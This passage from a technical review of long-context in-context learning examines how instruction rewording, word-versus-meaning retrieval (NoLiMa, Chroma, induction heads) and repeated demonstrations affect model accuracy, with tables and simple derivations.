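Each wording appears once in each position on both sides of the minus sign, so if one wording is simply better than the other, its advantage cancels out. A positive M would be direct evidence that matching helps. Xu and colleagues measured A(d, d) (Recall) and A(d, d′) (Paraphrase), but did not test the two prompts with d′ above the demonstrations.

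### Demonstrations reduce the effect of wording

Older experiments with short prompts give some idea of how much rewording an instruction hurts performance when examples are right beside it. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned (further trained) the language model T5, with 3 or 11 billion parameters, on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks that each come with a written definition and examples. They then tested it on tasks that were not in its training data, giving it either the definition alone or the definition with two correct examples.

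Gu and colleagues studied paraphrases by having crowd workers write a new dataset, Para-Instructions, with four separately worded instructions for each of 23 unseen tasks. The dataset reflects how different people explain the same task, whereas paraphrase tests usually ask for rewordings of an existing sentence. They found that changes to the instruction generally had unpredictable effects on performance and that demonstrations minimized those effects.

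They also damaged instructions on purpose, which shows how far the protection extends. The next table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, averaged here over six types of English task. These include judging whether a text answers a question and completing word analogies.

| Change to the instruction | Instruction only | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 52.6% |
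| 5 to 10 words replaced | 35.6% | 50.5% |
| Stop words (such as "the" and "you") deleted | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| All words shuffled | 12.2% | 49.1% |

Shuffling the words of an instruction, which turns it into nonsense, lowered the score by almost 28 points without examples and by 3.5 points with two examples. Replacing a few words, which is closer to a paraphrase, lowered it by 4.2 points without examples and by 2.1 with two.

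Gu and colleagues also gave the model the instruction for a different, randomly chosen task. With no examples, the model's score on judging whether a question can be answered dropped from 49.8% to 2.4%. With two examples, it dropped only from 63.6% to 53.3%, so the model did better with the wrong instruction and two examples than with the right instruction alone. This was usually true across all their tasks, although the two prompts scored about the same on the six task types in the table, at 40.1% and 39.8%.

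A model that solves the task under a completely wrong instruction is relying on the examples and largely ignoring the instruction, so it would also pass a test with paraphrased instructions. In a short prompt with good demonstrations, the instruction adds little, and stable accuracy across rewordings is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises them as equivalent.

The instruction has a larger role in Task Haystack, where it helps the model choose among the demonstrations of 16 or 64 tasks. If Mistral-7B and FILM-7B resembled T5, a paraphrase would lower their scores only slightly in a short prompt, and most of the loss of about 1 point would be specific to the long one. That would support Xu and colleagues' view that the models have trouble finding the demonstrations. The comparison is loose, though, because Gu and colleagues trained T5 specifically on prompts made of definitions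 and examples, and T5 is from an earlier generation than the other two models.

### Rewordings in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens

*LIFBENCH* (2024), a benchmark from East China Normal University and two partner institutions, tests more wordings, more models and much longer prompts. Each prompt starts with a short description of the situation, followed by a long context, and ends with the instruction. Because the instruction appears only once, the model has no other copy to match it to, and the results concern only the effect of wording in a long prompt.

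The 11 tasks use three kinds of context. The first is a long numbered list, from which the model has to return particular items. The second is a collection of documents, where it has to find duplicates or attach labels. The third is one very long document, made by joining Paul Graham essays, where it has to repeat, extract or recognise sentences marked as important. The list mixes random identifiers with everyday instructions for an AI model. The benchmark uses these instructions because models tended to follow them instead of doing the assigned task.

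The benchmark independently varies the length of the context, the wording of the instruction (called "expression") and the details filled into the instruction (called "variables"), such as the position of the item to return. The simplest list task has five wordings, six positions and six lengths from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, which makes 180 prompts. One wording is a command to retrieve the entry at a given position and display it immediately, while another is a question about what the element at that position is. The benchmark has 2,766 prompts across all tasks.

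The designers had GPT-4 and Claude rewrite each instruction more than 40 times, telling them to keep the meaning and avoid ambiguity, and then reviewed the results by hand. A separate program turned each rewording into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and grouped similar ones together. From each group, the designers took the usable rewording closest to the centre. This method picks wordings that differ from one another, and it made 12 of 16 models look less stable than a random choice of rewordings did. A robustness score therefore partly reflects how widely the tester searched for paraphrases.

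*LIFBENCH* measures stability separately for each of the three factors. For wording, the tester first computes the model's average score on a task for every wording. If Y is the set of those averages, then

IFS = σ(Y) / mean(Y)

where IFS stands for Instruction Following Stability and σ is the standard deviation. Despite the name, a lower value means a more stable model. For example, if five wordings give scores of 0.72, 0.76, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88, the mean is 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.057 and the IFS is 0.07.

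The designers tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the table shows some of them. "Instruct" marks a version trained to follow instructions, and "base" marks the version before that training.

| Model | Overall score | IFS, wording | IFS, variables | IFS, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.758 | 0.087 | 0.063 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4 | 0.738 | 0.066 | 0.101 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-72B instruct | 0.707 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.165 |
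| Qwen2.5-72B base | 0.552 | 0.145 | 0.094 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.1-70B instruct | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.076 | 0.263 |
| Llama-3.1-70B base | 0.433 | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.380 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.520 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.213 | 0.265 | 0.123 | 0.785 |

Qwen2.5-72B instruct was the least sensitive to wording of the 20 models, followed closely by GPT-4, and Qwen2.5-7B base was the most sensitive. For 17 of the 20, changing the wording moved scores more than changing the details of the request. Changing the context length had a larger effect than changing the wording for every model except GPT-4o, where the two effects were almost equal. The comparison with length is somewhat unfair to the Qwen models, because the designers had to cut off part of the longest contexts to make them fit.

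An IFS of 0.065 and a score of 0.707 imply that the scores for different wordings typically lie about 0.046, or 4.6 points out of 100, from their mean. This spread and the loss of about 1 point in Task Haystack measure different things. *LIFBENCH* measures how far apart the scores for several wordings are, regardless of which wording is best. Task Haystack measures the average change in score from one wording to another, so gains on some tasks can offset losses on others.

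Some of the spread must also be due to chance, because each wording's average comes from only 30 or 36 answers. If every answer were either right or wrong, with an independent 80% chance of being right, 36 answers per wording would give an IFS between 0.07 and 0.08 even if wording had no effect. The real contribution of chance is probably smaller, since the benchmark gives partial credit and uses the same contexts and details for every wording. Still, the IFS values for the most stable models are low enough that they may reflect little real sensitivity to wording.

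Partial credit also affects the scores. In the simplest list task, the model gets one point for the right format, two for giving any item from the list and one for giving the correct item. A wrong item from the list, in the right format, thus earns three points out of four. A reworded instruction can therefore raise the score by making the required format clearer, without helping the model find the correct item.

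The most consistent result is that models trained on instructions or dialogue had a lower IFS for wording than their base versions. This was true of all seven models that appear in both versions. Part of the difference comes from the formula, which divides the spread of the scores by their mean. Multiplying the IFS by the overall score roughly estimates the spread. For Qwen2.5-72B, the spread falls from about 0.080 in the base version to 0.046 in the trained one, so training seems to have made the model steadier. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rises from about 0.056 to 0.074. The smaller base model did so badly with every wording that its scores had little room to differ, and its high IFS mostly reflects the low mean. The trained version has the larger spread in three of the seven cases.

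Dividing by the mean also makes the result most relevant to long prompts harder to interpret. *LIFBENCH* reports that most models become less stable as the context grows and are usually least stable at the greatest length. For two of them, a Command-R model from August 2024 and Qwen2.5-7B instruct, sensitivity to wording grew noticeably faster than sensitivity to the details of the request. Wording may do more harm in long prompts, which the missing comparison in Task Haystack would test, but scores also fall with length. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 0.776 at 4,000 tokens to 0.666 at 128,000, which alone would raise its IFS by about 17% if the gap between wordings stayed the same. To find out whether the gap itself grows, a tester would need the standard deviation at each length, before dividing it by the mean.

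## Do models find relevant text by matching words or by meaning?

If long-context models find relevant text mainly by matching words (literal matching), as Xu and colleagues suspected, they should do badly when a question shares no words with the sentence that answers it. Paraphrased instructions are a weak test of this because they usually keep some of the original words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), short for "no literal matching", introduced a stronger needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the questions and needles have almost no words in common.

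### Needles that share no words with the question

Here is one needle with its question.

```
Needle: Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum.

Question: Which character has been to Helsinki?
```

The museum is in Helsinki, so the answer is Yuki. Unlike in the San Francisco test, the wording of the question doesn't help, so the model has to use its own knowledge to link the museum to the city.

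The benchmark has 58 such pairs, some of which need one step of inference and others two. If the needle says that Stuart has been vegan for years, a one-step question asks who cannot eat fish, and a two-step question asks who cannot eat brandade, a dish of salt cod. Modarressi and colleagues placed each needle at 26 depths in five haystacks of text from books, which makes 7,540 prompts at each length.

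They tested 13 models with claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. Each model's base score comes from prompts of 250 to 1,000 tokens. The table shows six of the 13 and GPT-4.1, which they tested later.

| Model | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
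| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 31.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9% | 32.6% | 13.7% |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their base score. The base score is slightly inflated because it uses each pair's best result from three short lengths, but that can't explain a fall from 97% to 43%.

A model that answers correctly in a short prompt must have the necessary knowledge and be able to draw the inference. A long prompt may make the inference harder, as well as making the relevant text harder to find. Du and colleagues saw models fail to solve problems in long prompts even when they could still recite the problems word for word.

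In one control, the question asked directly about what the needle said (who lives next to the museum, for example), and accuracy stayed almost perfect up to 32,000 tokens. This control restored the shared words but also removed the inference, so it doesn't show which change kept accuracy high. A second control kept the inference but offered a choice of character names, so that the question and the needle had a name in common. Accuracy was much higher than without the names. Choosing from a list is easier than answering freely, which may explain some of the gain, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the needle.

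Shared words can also mislead a model. Modarressi and colleagues added a sentence that contained the question's key word but had nothing to do with the answer. They define a model's effective length as the longest prompt at which it keeps 85% of its base score. The extra sentence cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. It would have had little effect on a model that selected sentences only by their relevance.

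Their explanation is that attention is less able to pick out relevant text in long prompts when there are no literal matches. The model divides its attention among all the text in the prompt. A sentence that repeats a rare word from the question can receive a large share even among thousands of others, while a sentence with only an indirect connection stands out less and competes with more text as the prompt grows.

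### Newer models and cited evidence

Small models still show the same decline. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives NoLiMa scores for two of them. As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering task, each lost less than 10 points over the same lengths. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model encodes token positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. This change shouldn't teach a model new facts, so missing knowledge cannot account for all of the original errors.

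The most recent evidence on larger models comes from *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026), which adapted NoLiMa by numbering the lines of the haystack and asking for both the answer and the lines that support it. A correct answer with the wrong lines may be a lucky guess. The paper tested 11 models on prompts of 10,000 to 1 million characters (up to roughly 240,000 tokens). The test is narrow, since it uses only two of NoLiMa's groups of needles, about a vegan and a person with lactose intolerance, and 16 combinations of needle and depth at each length.

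In prompts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models scored 9 to 19 points higher when asked to give line numbers as evidence than when asked for the answer alone. With the answer-only prompt, these models had evidently been missing needles that they were able to use. The two prompts also differ in other wording, so the request for line numbers may not account for the whole gain. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, gained nothing.

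Another version of the test puts two needles in the haystack. One says that a character is vegan, and the other says that brandade is a fish-based dish made with salted cod. The question asks who cannot eat brandade, so it shares a rare word with the second needle but not with the first. Banerjee and colleagues added the second needle to supply the missing fact, but the pair is also a reasonable test of word matching. The table shows how often seven of the models cited each needle.

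| Model | Needle with the shared word | Needle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| o3-mini | 88.4% | 54.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.2% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.8% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.4% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 71.3% |

The results for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are what word matching would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o show the opposite pattern, but they may still have noticed the sentence about brandade, since a model that already knows what brandade is can answer without that sentence and may not cite it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both needles nearly every time, so the lack of shared words hardly hindered them, at least with these needles.

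Banerjee and colleagues also tried to find the needles with an ordinary search program, which ranks lines by how close they are in meaning to the question. With two-step questions and a haystack of 1 million characters, they had to take the top-ranked 202,000 characters to include all the evidence. A sentence about a vegan and a question about brandade are therefore not close in meaning the way two paraphrases are. Connecting them requires knowing a fact about the dish, and a model that recognises paraphrases well may still fail to do so.

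### Chroma's experiment on degrees of similarity

Chroma makes the related objection that NoLiMa tests outside knowledge and non-literal matching together. By Chroma's count, 42 of the 58 pairs (72.4%) require outside knowledge. For *Context Rot*, Chroma therefore varied how similar the needle was to the question without requiring such knowledge.

Chroma wrote one question for a haystack of Paul Graham essays and another for a haystack of research papers. The question for the essays was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" For each question, Chroma wrote eight needles by hand, some close to the question and some more ambiguous. It measured closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and averaged the results of five embedding models. The needles for the essays scored from 0.445 to 0.775 and those for the papers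 from 0.521 to 0.829, where 1 is the maximum.

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, at eight prompt lengths and with the needle in 11 positions. In short prompts, the better models did well even with the needles least similar to their questions. As the prompts grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar half of the needles than for the more similar half. Each needle and its question stayed the same at every length, so the pairs had not become harder.

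This is the same pattern as in NoLiMa, without most of the trivia. But two questions are little evidence for a general claim, and embedding similarity mixes meaning with wording. A needle that scores 0.45 probably shares fewer words with the question than one that scores 0.78, and is also less clearly an answer. To separate the effects of wording and meaning, a tester would have to change only the number of shared words and keep the meaning fixed.

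Chroma also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers have more reason to buy its search software if long prompts are unreliable. It has published its code, so others can check the findings.

Chroma also tested distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The needle uses the phrase "the best writing tip I received" from the classmate, while three of the four distractors repeat the question's words, "writing advice I got from my". One distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it more. When Chroma hid the needle about writing among research papers, the wrong answers came most often from the second and third distractors. If the numbering follows Chroma's printed list, these are about the classmate's worst advice and the best advice from a high school classmate. Both repeat more of the question's wording than the needle does, which fits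 word matching. The fourth distractor repeats even more of it, with the whole phrase "best writing advice I got from my college classmate", yet it misled the models less often. In it, the writer adds that they no longer think so, and the models seem to have used that information.

### How an induction head copies

Studies of language models' internal workings offer more direct evidence than accuracy scores. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which work in parallel, each computing its own attention shares. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of head that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the prompt, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely to come next.

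Take the text "The lid broke. The lid", and treat each word as one token. The head completes it in three steps.

1. A head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. The representation of "broke" now includes the fact that "lid" came just before.
2. The model reaches the second "lid". An induction head in a later layer looks for a token that followed an earlier "lid", and it gives "broke" a large attention share. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls this step prefix matching.
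3. The head passes on information about "broke" and so raises the probability that "broke" comes next.

This procedure doesn't require knowing what a lid is. It also works on a random string of tokens, but it fails if the second sentence begins with "The cover", because "cover" has not appeared earlier. When the instruction at the end of a Task Haystack prompt is an exact copy of the original, this kind of head can match the two word by word. A paraphrase breaks the match wherever the wording differs.

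Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, but called their evidence "preliminary and indirect". If they were right and these heads worked only on exact tokens, models would probably struggle with paraphrases. It would also be hard to explain how models translate "potatoes" into the French "pommes de terre", which has a different number of tokens.

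### A second route, through the meaning of words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that copy whole words by meaning. They call these concept induction heads and the ordinary kind token induction heads. The idea of two routes comes from the psychology of reading, which holds that a reader can either sound out a word letter by letter or recognise it as a unit. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot", evidently because he could still recognise words as units but could no longer sound them out.

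The researchers studied four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. To find the concept heads, they needed words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They built a prompt from random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens and recorded the output of every head just before "waxwing" was due again. Next they replaced the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, so that the model had no "waxwing" to copy. They inserted one head's recorded output at the same point, supplied the "w", and checked whether "ax" had become more likely. For a set of such words, the score of a head is

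concept score = average of [P(c₂ with the head's output inserted) − P(c₂ without it)]

where c₂ is the second token of the word, "ax" in this case. The inserted output comes from before the "w", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries the whole word. To find the token heads, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the effect on the very next token.

Few heads scored high on both measures, and token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane"), its token heads attend to "window", the next piece to copy, while its concept heads attend to "ane", the last piece, where earlier research found that models tend to store a word's meaning.

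Feucht and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates the routes. They gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which the models had to continue with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They disabled one set of heads at a time by replacing the heads' outputs with an average taken from unrelated text. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7b.

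| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Gets much worse |

Copying English words is the only task that survives both changes, which is expected if either route can do it. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly. Disabling the token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9b. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with meaning too.

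With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote the same operation as a one-line list expression. Both models kept most of the content but lost some of the exact wording.

A last experiment tested what information the concept heads carry. The researchers took the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had passed on the word's meaning in a form that the model could express in another language.

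### Two routes in a long prompt

These experiments rule out the strongest version of the pattern-matching explanation, that models can use earlier text only by matching its tokens. They don't show how much a model relies on matching words and how much on meaning at 32,000 tokens, because Feucht and colleagues worked with lists of ten words and other short texts. NoLiMa and Chroma's experiment suggest that models rely more on matching words as the prompt grows. Models can connect a question to its needle without shared words in short prompts, but many need shared words to do it reliably in long ones. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash suggests that this need not be true of stronger models.

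One could test this on Task Haystack by disabling the token heads of a model such as Mistral-7B. If the model finds the demonstrations by matching the identical instruction, disabling these heads should barely change its accuracy with the paraphrase but lower its accuracy with the original wording to about the same level.

The large losses in NoLiMa don't predict the effect of rewording in Task Haystack, where Mistral-7B and FILM-7B lost about 1 point. A paraphrased instruction is close to the original in meaning and usually in words, so it is at the easy end of Chroma's scale. The model can also use the demonstrations and their format, while in NoLiMa the answer depends on one sentence.

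Recognising that two instructions describe the same task is also harder because similarity is not enough. "Decide whether the review is positive" and "Decide whether the product is good" are close in words and meaning but describe different tasks. A head that copies the meaning of single words would treat them as nearly alike. To tell them apart, the model has to combine the words into a representation of the whole task, and the experiments with word lists did not test whether it does.

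## What happens when the examples are repeated?

Repeating a demonstration adds no new information, whether the model relies on the demonstration's wording or its meaning. If only the content of the prompt mattered, a model would do equally well with one copy or ten. Xu and colleagues tested this with two further controls, Repeat and Repeat+Shuffle, in which the long prompt contains a single task.

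### A long prompt with one task in it

Repeat takes the short prompt p, with its instruction and demonstrations, and joins copies of it until the result is about as long as the prompt for 16 tasks:

Repeat: ŷ = LM(x | p ⊕ p ⊕ … ⊕ p)

Repeat+Shuffle changes the order of the demonstrations from copy to copy. With two copies, the kettle prompt might look like this.

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

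Review: The kettle boils in two minutes and looks good.
Answer: positive

Review: The lid broke within a week.
Answer: negative

Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The lid broke within a week.
Answer: negative

Review: The kettle boils in two minutes and looks good.
Answer: positive

Review: Quieter than my old one, and it pours without dripping.
Answer:
```

Neither prompt contains other tasks that could distract the model, and the last copy of the demonstrations comes right before the test. The table compares Repeat with the short prompt and with Recall, the ordinary prompt for 16 tasks. The scores in the Repeat row are the short-prompt scores minus the losses that Xu and colleagues report, 1.3 and 3.1 points.

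| Prompt | Mistral-7B | FILM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task ICL: one copy | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Repeat: copies up to about 16,000 tokens | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Recall: 16 different tasks | 74.8% | 75.4% |

When the prompt was full of relevant demonstrations, Mistral-7B's loss was about a third of its loss with 16 tasks, and FILM-7B's was about three quarters. The causes may differ between the two prompts, but the comparison shows that a large loss can occur without any competing tasks.

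On 1,600 test inputs, the losses amount to about 21 more wrong answers for Mistral-7B and 50 for FILM-7B. Chance typically moves the average by about 0.8 points, by the same rough estimate as for the paraphrases, so it could explain Mistral-7B's loss but is unlikely to explain FILM-7B's. Xu and colleagues call the drop surprising and suspect that long inputs may trigger failures in general, but say this needs more evidence.

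### Accuracy rises before it falls

In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the number of copies. They call this "multi-epoch" ICL because an epoch in ordinary training is one pass through the training data. Accuracy rose at first, then began to fall after more than eight copies. They note that repetition might even help someone who has few examples and plenty of computing power.

The rise is consistent with the losses in the table, given our estimate of how many copies the Repeat prompts contained. Sixteen tasks with four shots each take about 16,000 tokens, so the short prompt for one task averages about 1,000 tokens. Filling the same space with a single task therefore takes about 16 copies, twice the number at which accuracy began to fall.

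The number of copies differs between tasks because their prompts differ in length. With four examples per class, detecting puns takes eight demonstrations for its two classes, while sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes takes 56. A prompt of 500 tokens fits into the space 32 times, but one of 3,000 tokens fits only about five times. The average number of copies is probably higher than 16, because short prompts raise the average more than long ones lower it. For example, two tasks with prompts of 500 and 1,500 tokens have an average length of 1,000 tokens, but they need 32 and about 11 copies, which averages about 21 rather than 16.

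The losses in the table therefore come mostly from the falling part of the curve. The curve suggests that a second or third copy of an example helps, and the losses are not evidence that it does harm. This matters for ordinary users, whose prompts are more likely to contain an example two or three times than 16 times.

Eight copies of an average prompt also come to about 8,000 tokens, a quarter of either model's context window. Each added copy makes the prompt longer, so the curve alone can't show whether repetition or length causes the fall.

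Xu and colleagues found a more pronounced rise and fall when they repeated the experiment with 64 tasks and two shots. The average short prompt there has only about 390 tokens (25,000 divided by 64), so each copy contains fewer different examples. This is a hint that the effect depends on how varied the examples are, although the set of tasks also changed.

### Copied examples and new examples

New examples help the same models in short prompts. Going from four examples to eight, which roughly doubles the length of the prompt, raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Mistral-7B and 1.2 points for FILM-7B.

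In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) lengthened prompts with either new demonstrations or copies of the existing ones. Most experiments in the paper use DeepSeek-Coder-7B and simple rules for letters and lists, such as a → b for the next letter of the alphabet or a → A for the capital. New demonstrations raised both accuracy and a measure of how clearly the model's internal activations separate one task from another, while copies left both largely unchanged.

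This result is evidence against the idea that copying demonstrations is harmful in itself, at least for such simple rules. It provides little evidence about the effect of prompt length, because a demonstration like "a → b" is only a few tokens long, and even a prompt with many copies is short compared with the 16,000 tokens of Repeat.

Copies had larger effects in an experiment with images. Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024), in *VL-ICL Bench*, repeated examples up to four times for Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that accepts images as well as text. They used three tasks:

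- In Fast Open-Ended MiniImageNet, the model learns invented names, such as "dax", for two categories of object and then has to name a new image.
- In operator induction, the examples are images of sums such as "1 ? 3 = 4". The model works out which operation the question mark stands for and solves another sum.
- In CLEVR count induction, each example combines a picture of simple objects with an attribute, such as a colour, and a number. The model has to realise that the number is a count of the matching objects.

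The first three rows of the table use the same total number of shots, but each row has fewer distinct shots than the one before. The last row uses a single shot without copies.

| Examples | MiniImageNet | Operator induction | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 shots, once | 58.0% | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| 2 shots, twice | 62.5% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| 1 shot, four times | 60.0% | 13.3% | 19.5% |
| 1 shot, once | 0.5% | 10.0% | 29.8% |

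In MiniImageNet, copies worked as well as new examples. One-shot accuracy rose from 0.5% to 41.0% with two copies and 62.5% with three, although the copies added no new information. Zong and colleagues attribute the gain to a stronger link between the invented name and the object. But much of it may come from the model using the invented names at all, rather than from recognising the objects better. With only two categories, a model that picked one of the two names at random would be right about half the time.

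New examples seem to matter more in operator induction, which fits Zong and colleagues' view that such tasks need varied examples. A single equation can be ambiguous, since 2 ? 2 = 4 could be addition or multiplication, and repeating it adds no information. But the test has only 60 questions, so the gap between 18.9% and 13.3% is about three answers.

Copies can also reduce accuracy. On the CLEVR task, one-shot accuracy fell each time more copies were added, from 29.8% to 25.5%, 22.5% and then 19.5%. The loss of about 10 points is large, though the score without copies already had a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs. With two or more shots, copies had no consistent effect on any of the three tasks.

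### Overfitting to the examples

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in accuracy after many copies. One is that the model "overfits" the demonstrations, as models often do when they are trained on the same data too many times. An overfitted model relies on accidental features of its examples that don't hold for new inputs. In a prompt, this could happen if the model treated every copy as further evidence.

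To see how that would work, suppose a reader wants to estimate what share of all reviews are positive. The reader starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, which means that every share between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first. After p positive and n negative examples, the estimate is

(p + 1) / (p + n + 2)

Two positive examples and one negative give an estimate of 3/5, or 0.60. A reader who sees each example three times and mistakes the copies for new reviews counts six positive examples and three negative ones, which raises the estimate to 7/11, or 0.64. More copies bring the estimate closer to 2/3, the share of positive examples in the sample.

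The reader also becomes too confident. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.20 to 0.14, as if the reader had nine independent reviews. The estimate should have stayed at 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, because the copies add no information about other customers.

A duplicate can be evidence in other situations. If two customers independently wrote the same sentence, the second review would count as much as the first. Nothing in a Repeat prompt identifies the duplicates as copies, although sixteen identical sets of reviews in a row would make a human reader suspect it.

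The demonstrations in Task Haystack contain the same number of examples of each class, so repeating them can't distort this kind of estimate. With one positive and one negative review, the estimate is 0.50 for any number of copies. Overfitting would have to involve smaller details. In the kettle prompt, the only review that mentions a lid is negative. By the same formula, a reader who knows only that review would estimate that 2/3 of reviews mentioning a lid are negative. If the reader counted 16 copies as separate reviews, the estimate would be 17/18, or 0.94. A model that reasoned this way might label a review negative because it mentions a lid, even if it praises the lid.

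The mathematics of Jiang and colleagues provides a rough check on how much harm this can do overall. They analyse a simplified model with one attention layer, in which the result for a test input is an average. Each of the K demonstrations contributes one term, a₁ to a_K, and the test input contributes a term of its own, a_q, which is all the model has when there are no demonstrations. They prove that the result becomes more accurate as K grows, provided that the demonstrations are independent of one another. Copies violate that condition, but the same average still applies. With m copies of each demonstration, it becomes

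h = (m·a₁ + … + m·a_K + a_q) / (mK + 1)

Let μ be the result that the model would approach with an endless supply of new demonstrations, σ² the variance of one demonstration's term, and B the distance between a_q and μ. For a given test input, the expected squared error is then

E = (m²Kσ² + B²) / (mK + 1)²

Copies make the error smaller by reducing the weight of a_q, which comes from the model's behaviour without examples, but they also give more weight to whatever is unusual about the particular demonstrations. The error is smallest when m = B²/σ². This minimum falls at eight copies, the turning point in Task Haystack, if B² = 8σ². The next table shows the error for a task with eight demonstrations (four shots for each of two classes).

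| Copies of each demonstration | Squared error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 |
| 8 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.124 |
| No limit | 0.125 |

The error drops sharply at first, hardly grows after eight copies, and never returns to its value for one copy. Both models in Task Haystack, however, did worse with roughly 16 copies than with one. So in this simplified model, counting copies as evidence can explain why accuracy rises but not why it falls below its starting point. Overfitting could be stronger in a real model, which has many layers, because later copies of an example can receive information from earlier ones. As the lid example shows, it would be strongest in details that appear in only one demonstration.

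The formula also suggests why copies had their largest effects with one shot in the image experiment. With one demonstration, four copies reduce the weight of a_q from 1/2 to 1/5. With 15 demonstrations, four copies of each reduce it only from 1/16 to 1/61, so there is little to gain.

### Tokens that reinforce each other

Xu and colleagues' other explanation is that repetition can make a language model's output degenerate. In free writing, a model may get stuck repeating the same sentence. That can't happen in Task Haystack, where the model only chooses a label, but repetition could still change the probabilities of the labels.

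In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability a model assigns to it. When they gave LLaMA-7B the sentence "Answer is A" several times in a row, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 with enough repetitions. Researchers call this effect self-reinforcement. The team then repeated sentences from Wikipedia, sentences from books and sentences made of random words ten times each. The probability of the repeated sentence increased greatly in all the models they tested, which had between 125 million and 65 billion parameters. It increased even for random words, so the effect doesn't require a meaningful sentence.

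To find the smallest unit of the repetition effect, Yan and colleagues kept only some of the tokens in a sentence and replaced the others with new random tokens each time. In their example, "Apple there is red" might be followed by "Apple logo is red" and "Apple juice is red". Every time two tokens appeared together, the earlier one became a stronger cue for the later one. After several repetitions, the probability of the later token rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The distance between separated tokens made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models, especially for separated tokens.

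Models probably learn this tendency because it helps them predict ordinary text. Yan and colleagues counted words in a Wikipedia collection of 5.7 billion tokens and found that the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. Expecting further repetition therefore helps a model predict an encyclopedia article, even when it doesn't help the model judge whether a product review is positive.

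The habit can also help with a task, because through it the model learns the form of the answer. Yan and colleagues tested this with demonstrations from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. LLaMA-65B was just as likely to answer with A, B, C or D when they masked the questions and the text of the options, but much less likely when they replaced the option letters and the word "Answer:" with equivalents. Repeated copies could improve accuracy in the same way, by making it clearer which answers are allowed. That would fit the early rise in Task Haystack and the jump in MiniImageNet, where the model had to use invented names.

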